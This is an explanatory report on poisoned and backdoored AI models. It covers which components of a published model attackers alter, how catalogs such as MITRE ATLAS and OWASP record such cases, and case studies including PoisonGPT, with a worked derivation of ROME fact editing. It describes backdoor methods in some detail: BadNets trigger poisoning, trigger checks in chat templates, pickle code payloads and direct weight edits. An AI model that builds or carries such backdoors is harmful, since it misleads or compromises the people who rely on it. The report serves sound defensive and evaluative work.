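# Poisoned-model cases in AI security catalogs and what they prove

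## What can be altered in a published model

A poisoned model is an AI model that somebody has altered so that it harms the people who use it. Security writers use the term loosely for a model that misbehaves when it receives a secret signal, a model that repeats one planted falsehood, or an ordinary model whose file installs malware on the computer that opens it. Public catalogs of attacks, such as MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) and the risk lists of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), cite cases of "poisoned" and "backdoored" models. A reader needs to know which part of the model the attacker changed before judging any of these cases.

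Training a large model is expensive, so most people who want to run one download it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can publish and download models. The largest hub, Hugging Face, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). The copy that a user downloads has often passed through several intermediaries, any of whom can change it. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the original developers usually release a full-size model, and volunteers then produce the compressed versions that people run.

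A published model is a package of files. Its main component is the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it answers. The architecture specifies the model's layers and what each one computes, which fixes how the weights combine. Some file formats store the architecture as a computation graph, a full list of the operations and the connections between them. A language model also comes with settings and a chat template, which prepare the text that the model receives. Some models need an additional script to load them.

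### The weights

An attacker with a copy of the weights can fine-tune them, which means training them a little further on examples the attacker chooses, or can calculate a change to particular numbers and write it in directly. The result may be a targeted edit, which changes the model's answers about one fact or topic for everyone who asks, or a weight-level backdoor. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour stored in the weights that appears only in response to a trigger, which is a word, image or situation the attacker chose. A user can encounter a targeted edit by asking an ordinary question about the affected subject, whereas a backdoored model answers normally until the trigger appears.

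The classic example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which imagines a customer who pays a contractor to train an image classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes. The customer fixes the architecture, receives the weights and tests them on pictures the contractor has never seen. A dishonest contractor therefore has to deliver a network that scores about as well on this test as an honestly trained one, but gives the contractor's chosen answer whenever the trigger is present.

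In the first experiment, the network read handwritten digits, and the simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the ordinary pictures. The researchers copied randomly chosen training pictures, added the pixel to the copies, labelled them with a wrong digit, and mixed them in with the clean pictures. Training on this mixture adjusted the network's weights to reduce errors over the whole set, so the network learned to read ordinary digits correctly and to give a wrong answer when the pixel was present. Planting a backdoor this way is a form of data poisoning, which means corrupting a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

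Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false digit chosen by the attacker. The network without a backdoor was right 99.5% of the time, and the backdoored versions had an error rate on clean pictures at most 0.17 percentage points higher. When the pixel was present, they gave the attacker's digit in at least 99.91% of cases. A customer who tested only on clean pictures would have had no reason to reject the network.

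A second experiment used American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as one of the triggers. The backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for the clean network, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell further than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, which a customer might have noticed by checking each class separately. The researchers also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

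The backdoor partly survived further training. When the researchers retrained the last layers of a backdoored traffic-sign network to recognize Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger sticker. In a network retrained from one without a backdoor, the sticker lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points.

Attackers' methods have since advanced. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes triggers that change position from image to image, and face-recognition triggers as ordinary as sunglasses and earrings. Moving triggers cause problems for defences that try to reconstruct the trigger by assuming it stays in one place. Language models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) reports backdoors in open-weight models that occupy a small set of neurons near the end of the network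 and have very little effect on ordinary predictions.

A downloader can look for such an alteration by testing the model's behaviour, but a test can catch a trigger only if it happens to include it. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes a language model built to leak data. The paper's own check passed a version whose behaviour depended on the wording of the prompt, because all the prompts in the check had the same form.

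A person cannot read a matrix of weights the way they can read source code, as *ServeGuard* (2026) notes. Comparing the weights with a trusted clean copy works better. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) measures how far each row of weights has moved from such a copy and looks for outliers. When no clean copy exists, its scanner skips this step and relies partly on what the model writes. A verdict of "clean" then means only that the scanner found no evidence that met its criteria. *Lazare, veni foras* recommends that publishers also sign their models cryptographically. A signature lets a recipient detect any later change, but it cannot show that the weights were sound when signed.

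### The architecture and the computation graph

An attacker can also leave the weights unchanged and add operations to the graph that check for a trigger and override the normal result when it is present. The victim sees the same behavior as with a weight-level backdoor. SecurityWeek described a demonstration by the security firm HiddenLayer in which altered models performed normally until a trigger appeared in the image. One of them then failed to detect a person.

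Retraining replaces a model's weights but not its structure, so a backdoor in the structure can survive it, as *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) found on several benchmarks. A checksum of the weights won't detect a change to the structure, but Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) explain in *ShadowLogic* that a hash of the whole graph will, if there is a trusted release to compare it with.

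### The chat template and settings

A language model receives a conversation as one continuous sequence of text fragments. The chat template, which ships with the model, is the code that builds this sequence from the operator's instructions and the user's messages. It runs on every request, before the model processes any input. Most users assume it only handles formatting.

Fogel and colleagues showed that an altered template can check the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if it finds one, insert an extra instruction ahead of everything else. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can run to hundreds. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, and the researchers measured no decline without it. The user sees a wrong answer or a link chosen by the attacker, but not the instruction that produced it. The model itself is unchanged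 and would behave as its developer intended if the original template were restored. An attacker could make similar use of other settings, such as a system instruction embedded in the file or the markers that separate speakers.

The doctored files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans, but an altered template is among the easier changes to find because it is text that a person can read. In April 2026 the hub held over 1.8 million files in GGUF, a format that packs a compressed language model, its template and its settings into one file. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates among them, few enough that a hub could plausibly check each one against the developer's original.

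### The file format: pickle and safetensors

The remaining routes have little to do with what the model computes. Pickle is a Python file format, long used for models, that can run code when somebody opens a file. A pickle file holds a series of instructions for rebuilding a saved object, and Python carries them out in order. Some of these instructions fetch a named function from the software on the computer and call it with values from the file. A normal file uses them to reassemble the model, but an attacker can name a function that runs system commands, and Python will call that instead.

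A code payload is ordinary malicious software carried in a model's files. It runs when the model is loaded, before the model answers any questions, and has whatever access the loading program has. The model may work normally afterwards.

Scanners can read a pickle's instructions without running them. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub lists the functions that each uploaded pickle would import and highlights suspicious ones, but this is "not 100% foolproof". Harmless and malicious files can import the same functions, which makes them hard to tell apart. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Scanners can also miss a pickle inside an archive if they unpack the archive differently from the loading software.

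Hugging Face's replacement format, safetensors, removes the problem. A safetensors file consists of a short header that describes the arrays of numbers, followed by the numbers. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page states that loading one cannot run arbitrary code. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw that would allow it.

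Pickle is still in use, however. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Publishers who convert a model often keep the old pickle file beside the new one, as *PickleBall* (2025) observed, so an attack through pickle can remain possible after conversion.

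Safetensors also protects against less than its name suggests. It makes a file safe to load but doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe to use. Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign network would load normally from a safetensors file and still misread stop signs. Other formats with a good reputation have similar limits. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) rated GGUF and ONNX, a common graph format, as not vulnerable to code injection. That rating is fair, but it covers only one risk. Fogel and colleagues hid their templates in GGUF files, and Schulz and colleagues altered the graph in ONNX.

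Whether a model file can run code when it is loaded depends partly on the loading software. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, some of them in the "safe mode" of the Keras framework. They concluded that file format alone cannot guarantee safe loading.

### Loader scripts

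Some models use components that the standard libraries lack, so their publishers ship Python code along with the weights. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74% of the total. To load one of these models with the hub's usual library, the user enables the trust_remote_code option, which lets the publisher's scripts run with the user's privileges. An attacker can copy a respected model, add a few malicious lines to its script and publish the copy as an improved version, even if the weights are stored in safetensors.

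Loader scripts are source code, so reviewers can read them and check them with standard code-analysis tools. Tools made for model files are less useful because they are not built to examine these scripts. When Siddiq and colleagues ran several such tools, including PickleScan, on repositories with custom code, the tools reported nothing in the scripts that run at loading.

### Two senses of "backdoor"

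In ordinary computer security, a backdoor is an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, according to NIST's security glossary. In machine learning, the word means a behaviour that a trigger switches on, and it doesn't require anyone to gain access to a system.

Reports about models use "backdoor" both for a program that gives remote access to a computer and for a behaviour that a model has learned, often without saying which. *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security firm Rapid7, uses "backdoored" to describe model files on Hugging Face that install a remote-control program on the computer that loads them. Two of those files were 495 bytes long, far too small to hold a useful model. The two kinds of backdoor need different remedies. Cleaning the infected computer and changing its passwords deals with remote access, but a learned behaviour is present in every copy of the weights,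 including copies on computers that no intruder has touched.

| Component | Mechanism | Victim | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Backdoor or targeted edit in the learned numbers | Anyone who relies on the model's output | Comparison with a trusted copy; behavioural tests, which can miss an unknown trigger |
| Architecture or computation graph | Extra operations that respond to a trigger | Anyone who relies on the model's output | Hash of the whole graph, checked against a trusted release |
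| Chat template and settings | Hidden instructions in the prompt | Users of the model and of any software built on it | Reading the template; comparison with the developer's original |
| File format (pickle) | Code payload that runs on opening | Whoever loads the file | Scan of the file's instructions before loading |
| Loader script | Malicious Python code that runs at loading | Whoever loads the model and allows its code to run | Code review and source-code analysis |

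## How catalogs record a case, and five questions to ask of it

Four public catalogs collect poisoned-model cases or refer to them. ATLAS describes attacks on AI systems. OWASP's list of risks is guidance for people who build software on language models. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gathers reports of harm involving AI, and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records weaknesses in AI systems. Any of them can include a case in which no attacker altered a model, so a citation to a catalog proves little until the reader checks the entry itself.

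### Case records in ATLAS

ATLAS contains a list of techniques and a set of case studies. A technique is one thing an attacker might do, such as publishing a malicious model, and some techniques divide into narrower sub-techniques. A case study breaks a particular attack into steps and matches each step to a technique. According to MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), the cases added to ATLAS that year came from real attacks or from realistic red-team exercises, in which security specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses.

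Each record has a number, such as CS0023, and a summary. In the July 2026 data file, MITRE (2026) also gives each record a type, either "exercise", which researchers staged, or "incident", which somebody reported as a real event. Other fields list who carried out the attack, the target and the date. Incident records usually name a reporter too, the person or organization that brought the case to light. Most records link to the original articles or papers.

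Some of these fields need careful reading. The case "VirusTotal Poisoning" is dated 1 January 2020, but a second field marks that date as accurate only to the year. Another record describes a malicious package that reached users of PyTorch's pre-release software in December 2022, but the record's creation date is February 2022, ten months earlier. A larger problem is that no field records which component the attacker altered, how many people were affected or who, if anyone, checked the report. Readers have to work these out from the summary, the steps and the linked sources.

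An incident need not be a successful attack, either. In one, the security firm Check Point found malware containing text apparently meant to make AI-based detectors report it as harmless. The text did not work on the models Check Point tested, and the malware looked unfinished. Another incident concerns ProKYC, a tool on sale to criminals for getting past identity checks with deepfakes. MITRE introduces the steps in that record as ways a bad actor "could use" the service.

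Outsiders can propose cases. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe new procedures for submitting techniques, defences and case studies, and a move to monthly releases. Sixteen organizations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, contributed to the project, which produced more than twenty new case studies. Cunningham and Dotter mention no procedure for checking that a case happened as its submitter describes it. MITRE's staff may well check, but the records do not show the result. Readers therefore have to rely mainly on the linked sources to check a case, and some records have none. The incident "VirusTotal Poisoning" has no references, so readers have only a summary of what researchers at the security firm McAfee found.

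MITRE applies a stricter rule in ATT&CK, its older catalog of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE's *Contribute* requires evidence that real adversaries have used a technique, and rules out hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and behaviour seen only in red-team exercises. ATLAS accepts laboratory evidence and marks it with a grade, but a security team used to ATT&CK might assume that everything in ATLAS meets the stricter standard.

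The public case studies may also leave out attacks that some companies know about. In September 2024 MITRE launched a separate exchange called AI Incident Sharing. Anyone can submit an incident, but MITRE shares the protected, anonymized data only with trusted contributors. SecurityWeek reported that organizations become candidates for this group by submitting data.

### Maturity grades

In September 2025 MITRE began to grade each technique by the evidence behind its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades:

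- Feasible means that the technique works "in a research or academic setting".
- Demonstrated means that it was effective "in a red team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system".
- Realized means that a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident that targeted an AI-enabled system.

A grade reflects the strongest evidence for a technique, so a single incident is enough for Realized under this definition. The grade does not measure how common or harmful the technique is.

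The July 2026 release has a family of techniques that corresponds fairly closely to the components of a published model:

| Technique | What the attacker does | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate AI Model (parent) | Alters a model or the components packaged with it | Realized |
| Poison AI Model | Changes the weights, directly or through training | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture | Changes the layers or adds operations to the graph | Demonstrated |
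| Modify Prompt Construction Logic | Changes the chat template or related settings | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware | Puts a code payload in the model's files | Realized |

The grade for the parent technique, Manipulate AI Model, matches the highest grade among its sub-techniques, and only Embed Malware has reached Realized. The evidence from real attacks therefore concerns ordinary malware in a model's files. It doesn't establish that criminals have planted weight-level backdoors, though a reader could reasonably conclude that from seeing "Realized" beside MITRE's description of the parent, which mentions changes to weights, architecture and prompt logic, and models that turn malicious only for selected inputs.

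The mistake could misdirect a security team's effort. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter that sorts the techniques by maturity, which they expect to help users set priorities. A team that looked only at the parent's grade might focus on finding hidden triggers while its engineers kept loading pickle files from strangers.

In other parts of the catalog, one grade covers several components, with no sub-techniques to separate them. MITRE grades the publication of poisoned models as Realized, and its definition includes manipulated weights, configurations and architecture as well as serialized code. A reader has to go through the cases to find out which of these have been used by real attackers. "Unsafe AI Artifacts" is also Realized and covers both chat templates and serialized models, although altering a template is only Demonstrated as a separate technique. The Realized grade for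 Training Data Poisoning is similarly broad, covering anything from a general loss of accuracy to a backdoor.

Even the grade for Poison AI Model doesn't distinguish a backdoor from a targeted edit. The definition covers changes to particular facts and topics, so either can count as a demonstration. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, for example, researchers wrote a false fact into a public model without using a secret trigger.

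Some of the grades are also hard to reconcile. MITRE grades Embed Malware as Realized, but gives its lowest grade, Feasible, to taking over a whole machine through a malicious model or other AI artifact. Both grades could be right if attackers have published such files but nobody has documented a complete takeover that resulted. Or MITRE may not yet have matched the takeover entry, which dates only from March 2026, with the older cases.

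### OWASP's list

OWASP publishes a list of ten major risks for applications built on language models. Its entry on poisoning, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, defines the risk, recommends ten preventive measures, describes five attack scenarios, and lists eleven references.

OWASP does not present its five scenarios as events, and it gives no date, attacker or victim for any of them. In one, a competitor creates false documents for training and the model repeats their errors. In another, an attacker inserts a backdoor trigger, which could let them bypass a login check or steal data. Two scenarios mention prompt injection, in which an attacker puts hostile instructions in the text that a model reads. That attack can work without changing the model's files.

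The OWASP entry mentions actual events only in its references, which are not sorted by kind of evidence. The ATLAS record of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users goaded into abusive language in 2016, is followed by PoisonGPT, a demonstration. An article by the security firm JFrog about malicious models on Hugging Face appears further down, as does *Sleeper Agents*, a research paper from the AI company Anthropic. JFrog's title uses "backdoor" in the ordinary security sense, whereas *Sleeper Agents* describes hidden behaviours that Anthropic's researchers trained into their own models. OWASP does separate the two risks in the entry's text, which notes that shared models can carry malware as well as the effects of poisoned data. A writer who cites the entry as proof that attackers backdoor models still needs to specify which reference supports the claim.

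### The AI Incident Database and AVID

The same event can appear in several catalogs under different headings. The MITRE ATLAS record describes the Tay case as a poisoning attack and links to Incident 6 in the AIID and to an AVID entry that classes the case as a vulnerability. A writer who cites all three records of this one event has not found three independent confirmations.

Many of the AIID entries that MITRE cites have "alleged", "reportedly" or "purportedly" in their titles, a sign that the editors are recording a claim without vouching for it. A case listed as an "incident" in the AIID can also be classified differently in ATLAS. For example, language models sometimes invent the names of software packages, and an attacker could register such a name and publish malware under it. MITRE classes this case as an exercise because researchers discovered the risk and no attack had taken place.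 The ATLAS record links to Incident 731 in the AIID, whose title refers to thousands of downloads of packages with "potential malware".

### Five questions

None of these catalogs is designed to establish whether a real attacker altered a model and harmed somebody. A reader who wants to know can ask five questions of any case:

1. Which component of the model did somebody alter?
2. Who altered it, and with what intent?
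3. Did anyone outside the test load the altered model?
4. Did anyone observe harm?
5. Who confirmed the account?

The component determines what a case can be evidence for. A pickle file with a code payload shows that attackers use model files to deliver malware, but it is not evidence about weight-level backdoors. Catalog headings are a poor guide to the component because a heading such as "poisoned model" can cover both, as the maturity grades show. The original report is a better source, especially if the investigators published the malicious code or compared the altered files with clean ones. In some cases, nobody altered a model.

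Intent can be difficult to establish when a catalog lists the actor as "Unknown", as ATLAS does for many incidents. An anonymous upload to a model hub might come from a criminal or from a researcher testing the hub's scanners. The payload may offer a clue, since code that connects to a working command server is more suspicious than code that opens the calculator to show that it can run.

People can download a harmful file from a public hub, but the file may never have harmed anyone. Download counts are weak evidence of victims because they can include downloads by automated scanners and researchers, and someone who downloads a file may never load it. Stronger evidence would be traces of the payload on a victim's computer, or records of infected machines contacting the attacker's server.

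The verbs in a record help show whether an attack caused harm or only could have. "Could", "may" and "can" describe what an attack makes possible, but security reports often move from these words to statements of fact within a paragraph. An account of observed harm should identify a victim or a measurable loss. In one ATLAS incident, according to MITRE, two people in China got past a tax office's facial recognition system and fraudulently collected $77 million.

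The security company that discovers an incident is often the one that reports it, and it may sell a product that protects against the same attack. Its report may be accurate, but confirmation from the victim, the model hub or a court would provide independent evidence. MITRE's record on the identity-checking service ID.me includes such evidence. A man used fake driving licences and photographs of himself in wigs to pass the service's checks, and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. The record links to US Justice Department announcements of his indictment and his prison sentence of six years and nine months. Few records in the catalog are as well supported, although this case does not involve poisoning because he did not alter a model.

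Many cases leave at least one of the five questions unanswered. Those answers should stay "unknown", because a report that mentions no victims does not prove there were none.

### ShadowRay

In ShadowRay (CS0023), unknown attackers took over computers that organizations were using for AI work. Ray is open-source software that spreads such work across a cluster, a group of connected machines. It lets remote users run any code on the cluster without verifying their identity, and its default settings may leave the cluster open to the internet. The security firm Oligo discovered that attackers had been exploiting exposed clusters for at least seven months.

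MITRE's summary does not report a change to any component of a model, so the question of who loaded an altered model does not apply. The attackers were able to run code on machines that may have held models. One can infer that someone with that access could replace a model with a malicious version, but the summary does not describe anyone doing so.

The intrusion was real, and attackers spent seven months exploiting other people's systems outside any test. The extent of the harm is less clear. MITRE writes that adversaries "can" use a victim's computing power and steal valuable information. It also reports the researchers' estimate that the compromised machines were worth nearly $1 billion, but that figure doesn't measure the victims' losses.

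Oligo discovered the attacks and is also the reporter named in the record. The references include an article on the same campaign by a second security firm, Protect AI, and a statement from Anyscale, which maintains Ray. Anyscale fixed four of the five flaws that researchers had reported to it. It disputes the fifth, the lack of authentication, saying that this was a design decision and that Ray belongs on a safe network. The dispute is about who was responsible for the exposure. ShadowRay is good evidence that attackers target the machines people use to build AI, but it should not be counted as a case of an altered model.

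### Clearview AI

The Clearview AI record (CS0006) is also an incident, although its only named intruder was a security researcher. Clearview AI sells a facial recognition tool that searches publicly available photographs, and police forces have used it. The company protected its source code repository with a password but configured it so that anyone could register an account. The researcher, from the security firm spiderSilk, got in and found working credentials, copies of the company's applications, and keys to cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples.

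The researcher did not alter a model, so nobody could have loaded an altered one. Exposing Clearview AI's secrets to outsiders was a harm of a kind, but there is no report that the system misidentified a face as a result. MITRE connects the case to poisoning in only one sentence, which reasonably warns that a bad actor with access to training data "has the ability" to cause a misclassification of their choice, but no such attack took place.

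The record has no reporter, unlike every other incident from CS0001 to CS0043. Its references are press articles, and they do not all support the same claim. The TechCrunch article is about the security lapse. The New York Times article is a profile of the company, published in January 2020, three months before MITRE's date for the incident.

MITRE classifies the Clearview AI case as an incident and the MathGPT case as an exercise, and the reason for the difference is not obvious. MathGPT was a public website that used a language model to solve mathematics problems. In January 2023 an outsider, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, typed specially written questions into it, obtained its secret access key and carried out an attack that disrupted the service. Both cases involved live systems, and Stumpp went further than the spiderSilk researcher by interfering with one. The Clearview AI record dates from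 the day MITRE created the catalog in October 2020, so MITRE may have classified the two cases by different standards. Anyone who counts real attacks by filtering the catalog for incidents would include Clearview AI and leave out MathGPT.

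## PoisonGPT: a false fact written into a public model

In July 2023 the security firm Mithril Security announced that it had put a doctored language model, which it called PoisonGPT, on Hugging Face. Most of the model's answers were ordinary, but it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. MITRE lists the case in ATLAS as an exercise. In this case, unlike ShadowRay and Clearview AI, someone altered a model's weights.

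### The demonstration

In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe downloading GPT-J-6B, a model with about six billion weights from the open-source research group EleutherAI, and running a published editing program on it. The program needed a subject ("first man who landed on the moon"), a sentence about that subject for the model to complete, and the new ending, "Yuri Gagarin". Gagarin was the first human in space, but Neil Armstrong was the first person on the Moon.

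They then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which lacks the "h" of the real group's name. Their post describes a hypothetical school that builds a history chatbot on this copy by mistake. When a student asks who first set foot on the Moon, the chatbot names the wrong man, but it answers another question correctly.

According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, but it did not reveal that the model would repeat a falsehood. Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned its plan to upload the model.

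Hugging Face disabled the page for breaking its rules on deceptive content. Huynh and Hardouin attribute the removal to their public admission that the model was malicious. If so, the removal isn't evidence that Hugging Face could have found the model on its own, and nobody knows how long the model would have stayed up if Mithril hadn't disclosed it.

Vice reported that the model had more than 40 downloads by then. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told the magazine that the downloaders probably knew about the alteration and wanted to study it. He thought it "highly unlikely" that anyone had left out the "h" by accident and used the model unknowingly. This is a guess by an interested party, but it is plausible for so few downloads.

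The post also promoted a Mithril product. At the beginning and end, Huynh and Hardouin invited readers to join the waiting list for AICert, a tool that would cryptographically tie a model to the data and code that produced it. A Hugging Face spokesperson told Vice that Mithril's framing worked "as an advertisement for their company", but agreed that the origin of models and data was a key issue. A user could have avoided PoisonGPT without AICert by checking the publisher's name or comparing the weights with EleutherAI's. AICert addresses the wider problem that outsiders cannot verify what data and code produced even the genuine GPT-J.

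The firm's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its claims about stealth, but little reason to doubt the edit itself, because Huynh and Hardouin published their code and kept a second copy of the model online under Mithril's own name. The change log of Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023) dates that upload to 2 July 2023.

### How Rank-One Model Editing works

The editing program used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues developed to investigate where a language model stores facts. In their 2022 paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they warned that people could abuse the method to add misinformation to a model.

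A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention component moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward component processes each token's vector separately.

Meng and colleagues ran 1,000 factual prompts through GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to find which parts of it matter for recalling a fact. They ran each prompt normally, then again with random noise added to the subject's name, which cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. In a third kind of run, they kept the noise but restored a single internal vector to its value from the normal run. Restoring the vector for the last token of the subject, at a layer about a third of the way up, recovered 8.7 of the lost points on average. The feed-forward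 components accounted for most of the effect at that position.

This suggested that feed-forward components in the middle layers look up facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name. ROME treats one such component as a memory that pairs keys with values. The key k is a vector that represents the subject. The component multiplies k by a weight matrix W to produce the value v, a vector that carries information about the subject to later layers. If the columns of K are all the stored keys and the columns of V are the matching values, then WK ≈ V.

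An editor wants one chosen key, k∗, to produce a new value, v∗, with as little disturbance as possible to the other pairs. In mathematical terms, the new matrix W′ should keep the total squared difference between W′K and V as small as it can be while satisfying W′k∗ = v∗. The solution is:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. C is KKᵀ, a matrix that records how strongly the keys use each direction and which directions they use together. Nobody has a list of every key in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample of Wikipedia text. Λ is a column vector: the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the old matrix gives, divided by a single number that scales the correction to close that gap exactly.

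The formula follows from ordinary least squares. If W was already the best fit to the stored pairs, then WC = VKᵀ. Using a Lagrange multiplier to impose the condition W′k∗ = v∗ gives W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Substituting the update into W′k∗ = v∗ then determines Λ.

Multiplying a column by a row gives a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the original row. Such a matrix has rank one, which gives the method its name.

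### A worked example

In a simple example, the memory has only two dimensions, and W and C are both the identity matrix, which returns any vector unchanged. The key for "first man who landed on the moon" is k∗ = (1, 0). The old matrix W returns (1, 0), which represents Armstrong. The attacker wants it to return v∗ = (0, 1), which represents Gagarin.

The gap between the two values is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The denominator is (1, 0) multiplied by (1, 0), which is 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). Writing each matrix row by row, with a semicolon between rows, the edit is:

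W′ = [1, 0; 0, 1] + [−1, 0; 1, 0] = [0, 0; 1, 1]

The new matrix maps the key (1, 0) to (0, 1), so the Moon question now leads to Gagarin. The key (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited one, still maps to (0, 1), so the edit would not affect an unrelated subject with that key.

Most pairs of subjects have keys that overlap to some degree. For example, the key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key, so the edit changes its value from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). The edit adds Λ multiplied by (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk to the output for any key k, so the change grows with the overlap between k and the edited key. Side effects should therefore be most common among closely related subjects.

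In a real model, the editor must also find k∗ and v∗. Meng and colleagues averaged the key, k∗, over about 50 short texts that ended with the subject's name, so that it would not depend on the words before the name. For v∗, they searched for a vector that made the model predict the new answer, with a penalty for changing how the model completed "[subject] is a". The remaining step is the single matrix update.

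### How well the edits take

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-J, the model Mithril later used, with 2,000 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they had built. After each edit, they checked the edited statement, rephrased versions of it, and statements about neighbouring subjects for which the old answer was still correct. For example, editing the Eiffel Tower's location should not change the model's answers about where other Paris landmarks are.

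| Version of GPT-J | Prefers the false answer, edited statement | Prefers the false answer, rephrased | Prefers the true answer, neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

"Prefers" means the model gave one answer a higher probability than the other. It might still have written something else, so the figures are slightly higher than a count of actual replies would be. They still support Mithril's basic claim. ROME inserted a false statement almost every time, and the change held when the prompt was reworded. Fine-tuning on the same statement was just as effective but corrupted the neighbouring facts.

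Scores on neighbouring facts fell slightly under ROME, by about four percentage points. Huynh and Hardouin wrote that the edited model "operates accurately" on every prompt except the target, which is a stronger claim than these results support. Their post contains no test of neighbouring facts.

An edit can also lead a model to produce other falsehoods. Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, and the model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers rated text from models edited with ROME as more consistent with the inserted fact, but somewhat less fluent, than text from models edited with a restrained form of fine-tuning.

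The edits work in only one direction. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When the author reversed the subject and the object, the model wrote about the Colosseum, as though it had never been edited. The edit had given a new value to the key for the Eiffel Tower but not to the key for Rome. By the same reasoning, a student who asked Mithril's chatbot what Neil Armstrong was famous for might well have received the right answer.

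Later work suggests that the old fact remains in the model. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, looked for weights that many edits have in common. They trained a single mask, a pattern that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero, on thousands of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. The mask removed 10% of the layer's weights, and the model again favored the original answer in 82% of edits not used in training. They concluded that an edit produces an exaggerated signal that draws the attention of later layers and overrides the original fact without erasing it.

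*Believe It or Not* (2025) compared several ways of implanting false facts, including AlphaEdit, a more recent method from the same family as ROME. These direct edits did not implant facts robustly. Training the model on a varied set of invented documents worked better, though less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world. An attacker who wanted a falsehood to survive follow-up questions would probably choose this training method, although it takes more effort, and a false claim about the Moon landing would be difficult to implant.

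### How stealthy was it?

Huynh and Hardouin argued that evaluation could hardly detect the edit, because the accuracy of the edited and original models differed by only 0.1% on the ToxiGen benchmark. The ATLAS record repeats the argument. According to PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT*, which reproduces much of that record, the small difference means the model's behaviour "can be difficult to detect".

ToxiGen is poor evidence for the conclusion, though the conclusion may be true. *ToxiGen* (2022) tests whether software can recognize subtle hate speech, using about 274,000 machine-written sentences, some toxic and some harmless, that mention 13 minority groups. There is no reason to expect an edit about the Moon landing to change a model's score, and even a model with many such edits might pass.

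The 0.1-point difference may also amount to only about one answer. TrustyAI's *Toxicity Measurement* reports an accuracy of 41.702% for a sample ToxiGen run on GPT-2 XL, with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, which fits 392 correct answers out of 940. If Mithril used the same questions, one answer would change the score by about 0.1 points. The small difference is good evidence that the edit didn't change the model's judgements of toxicity, but it doesn't show whether the edit affected its factual claims.

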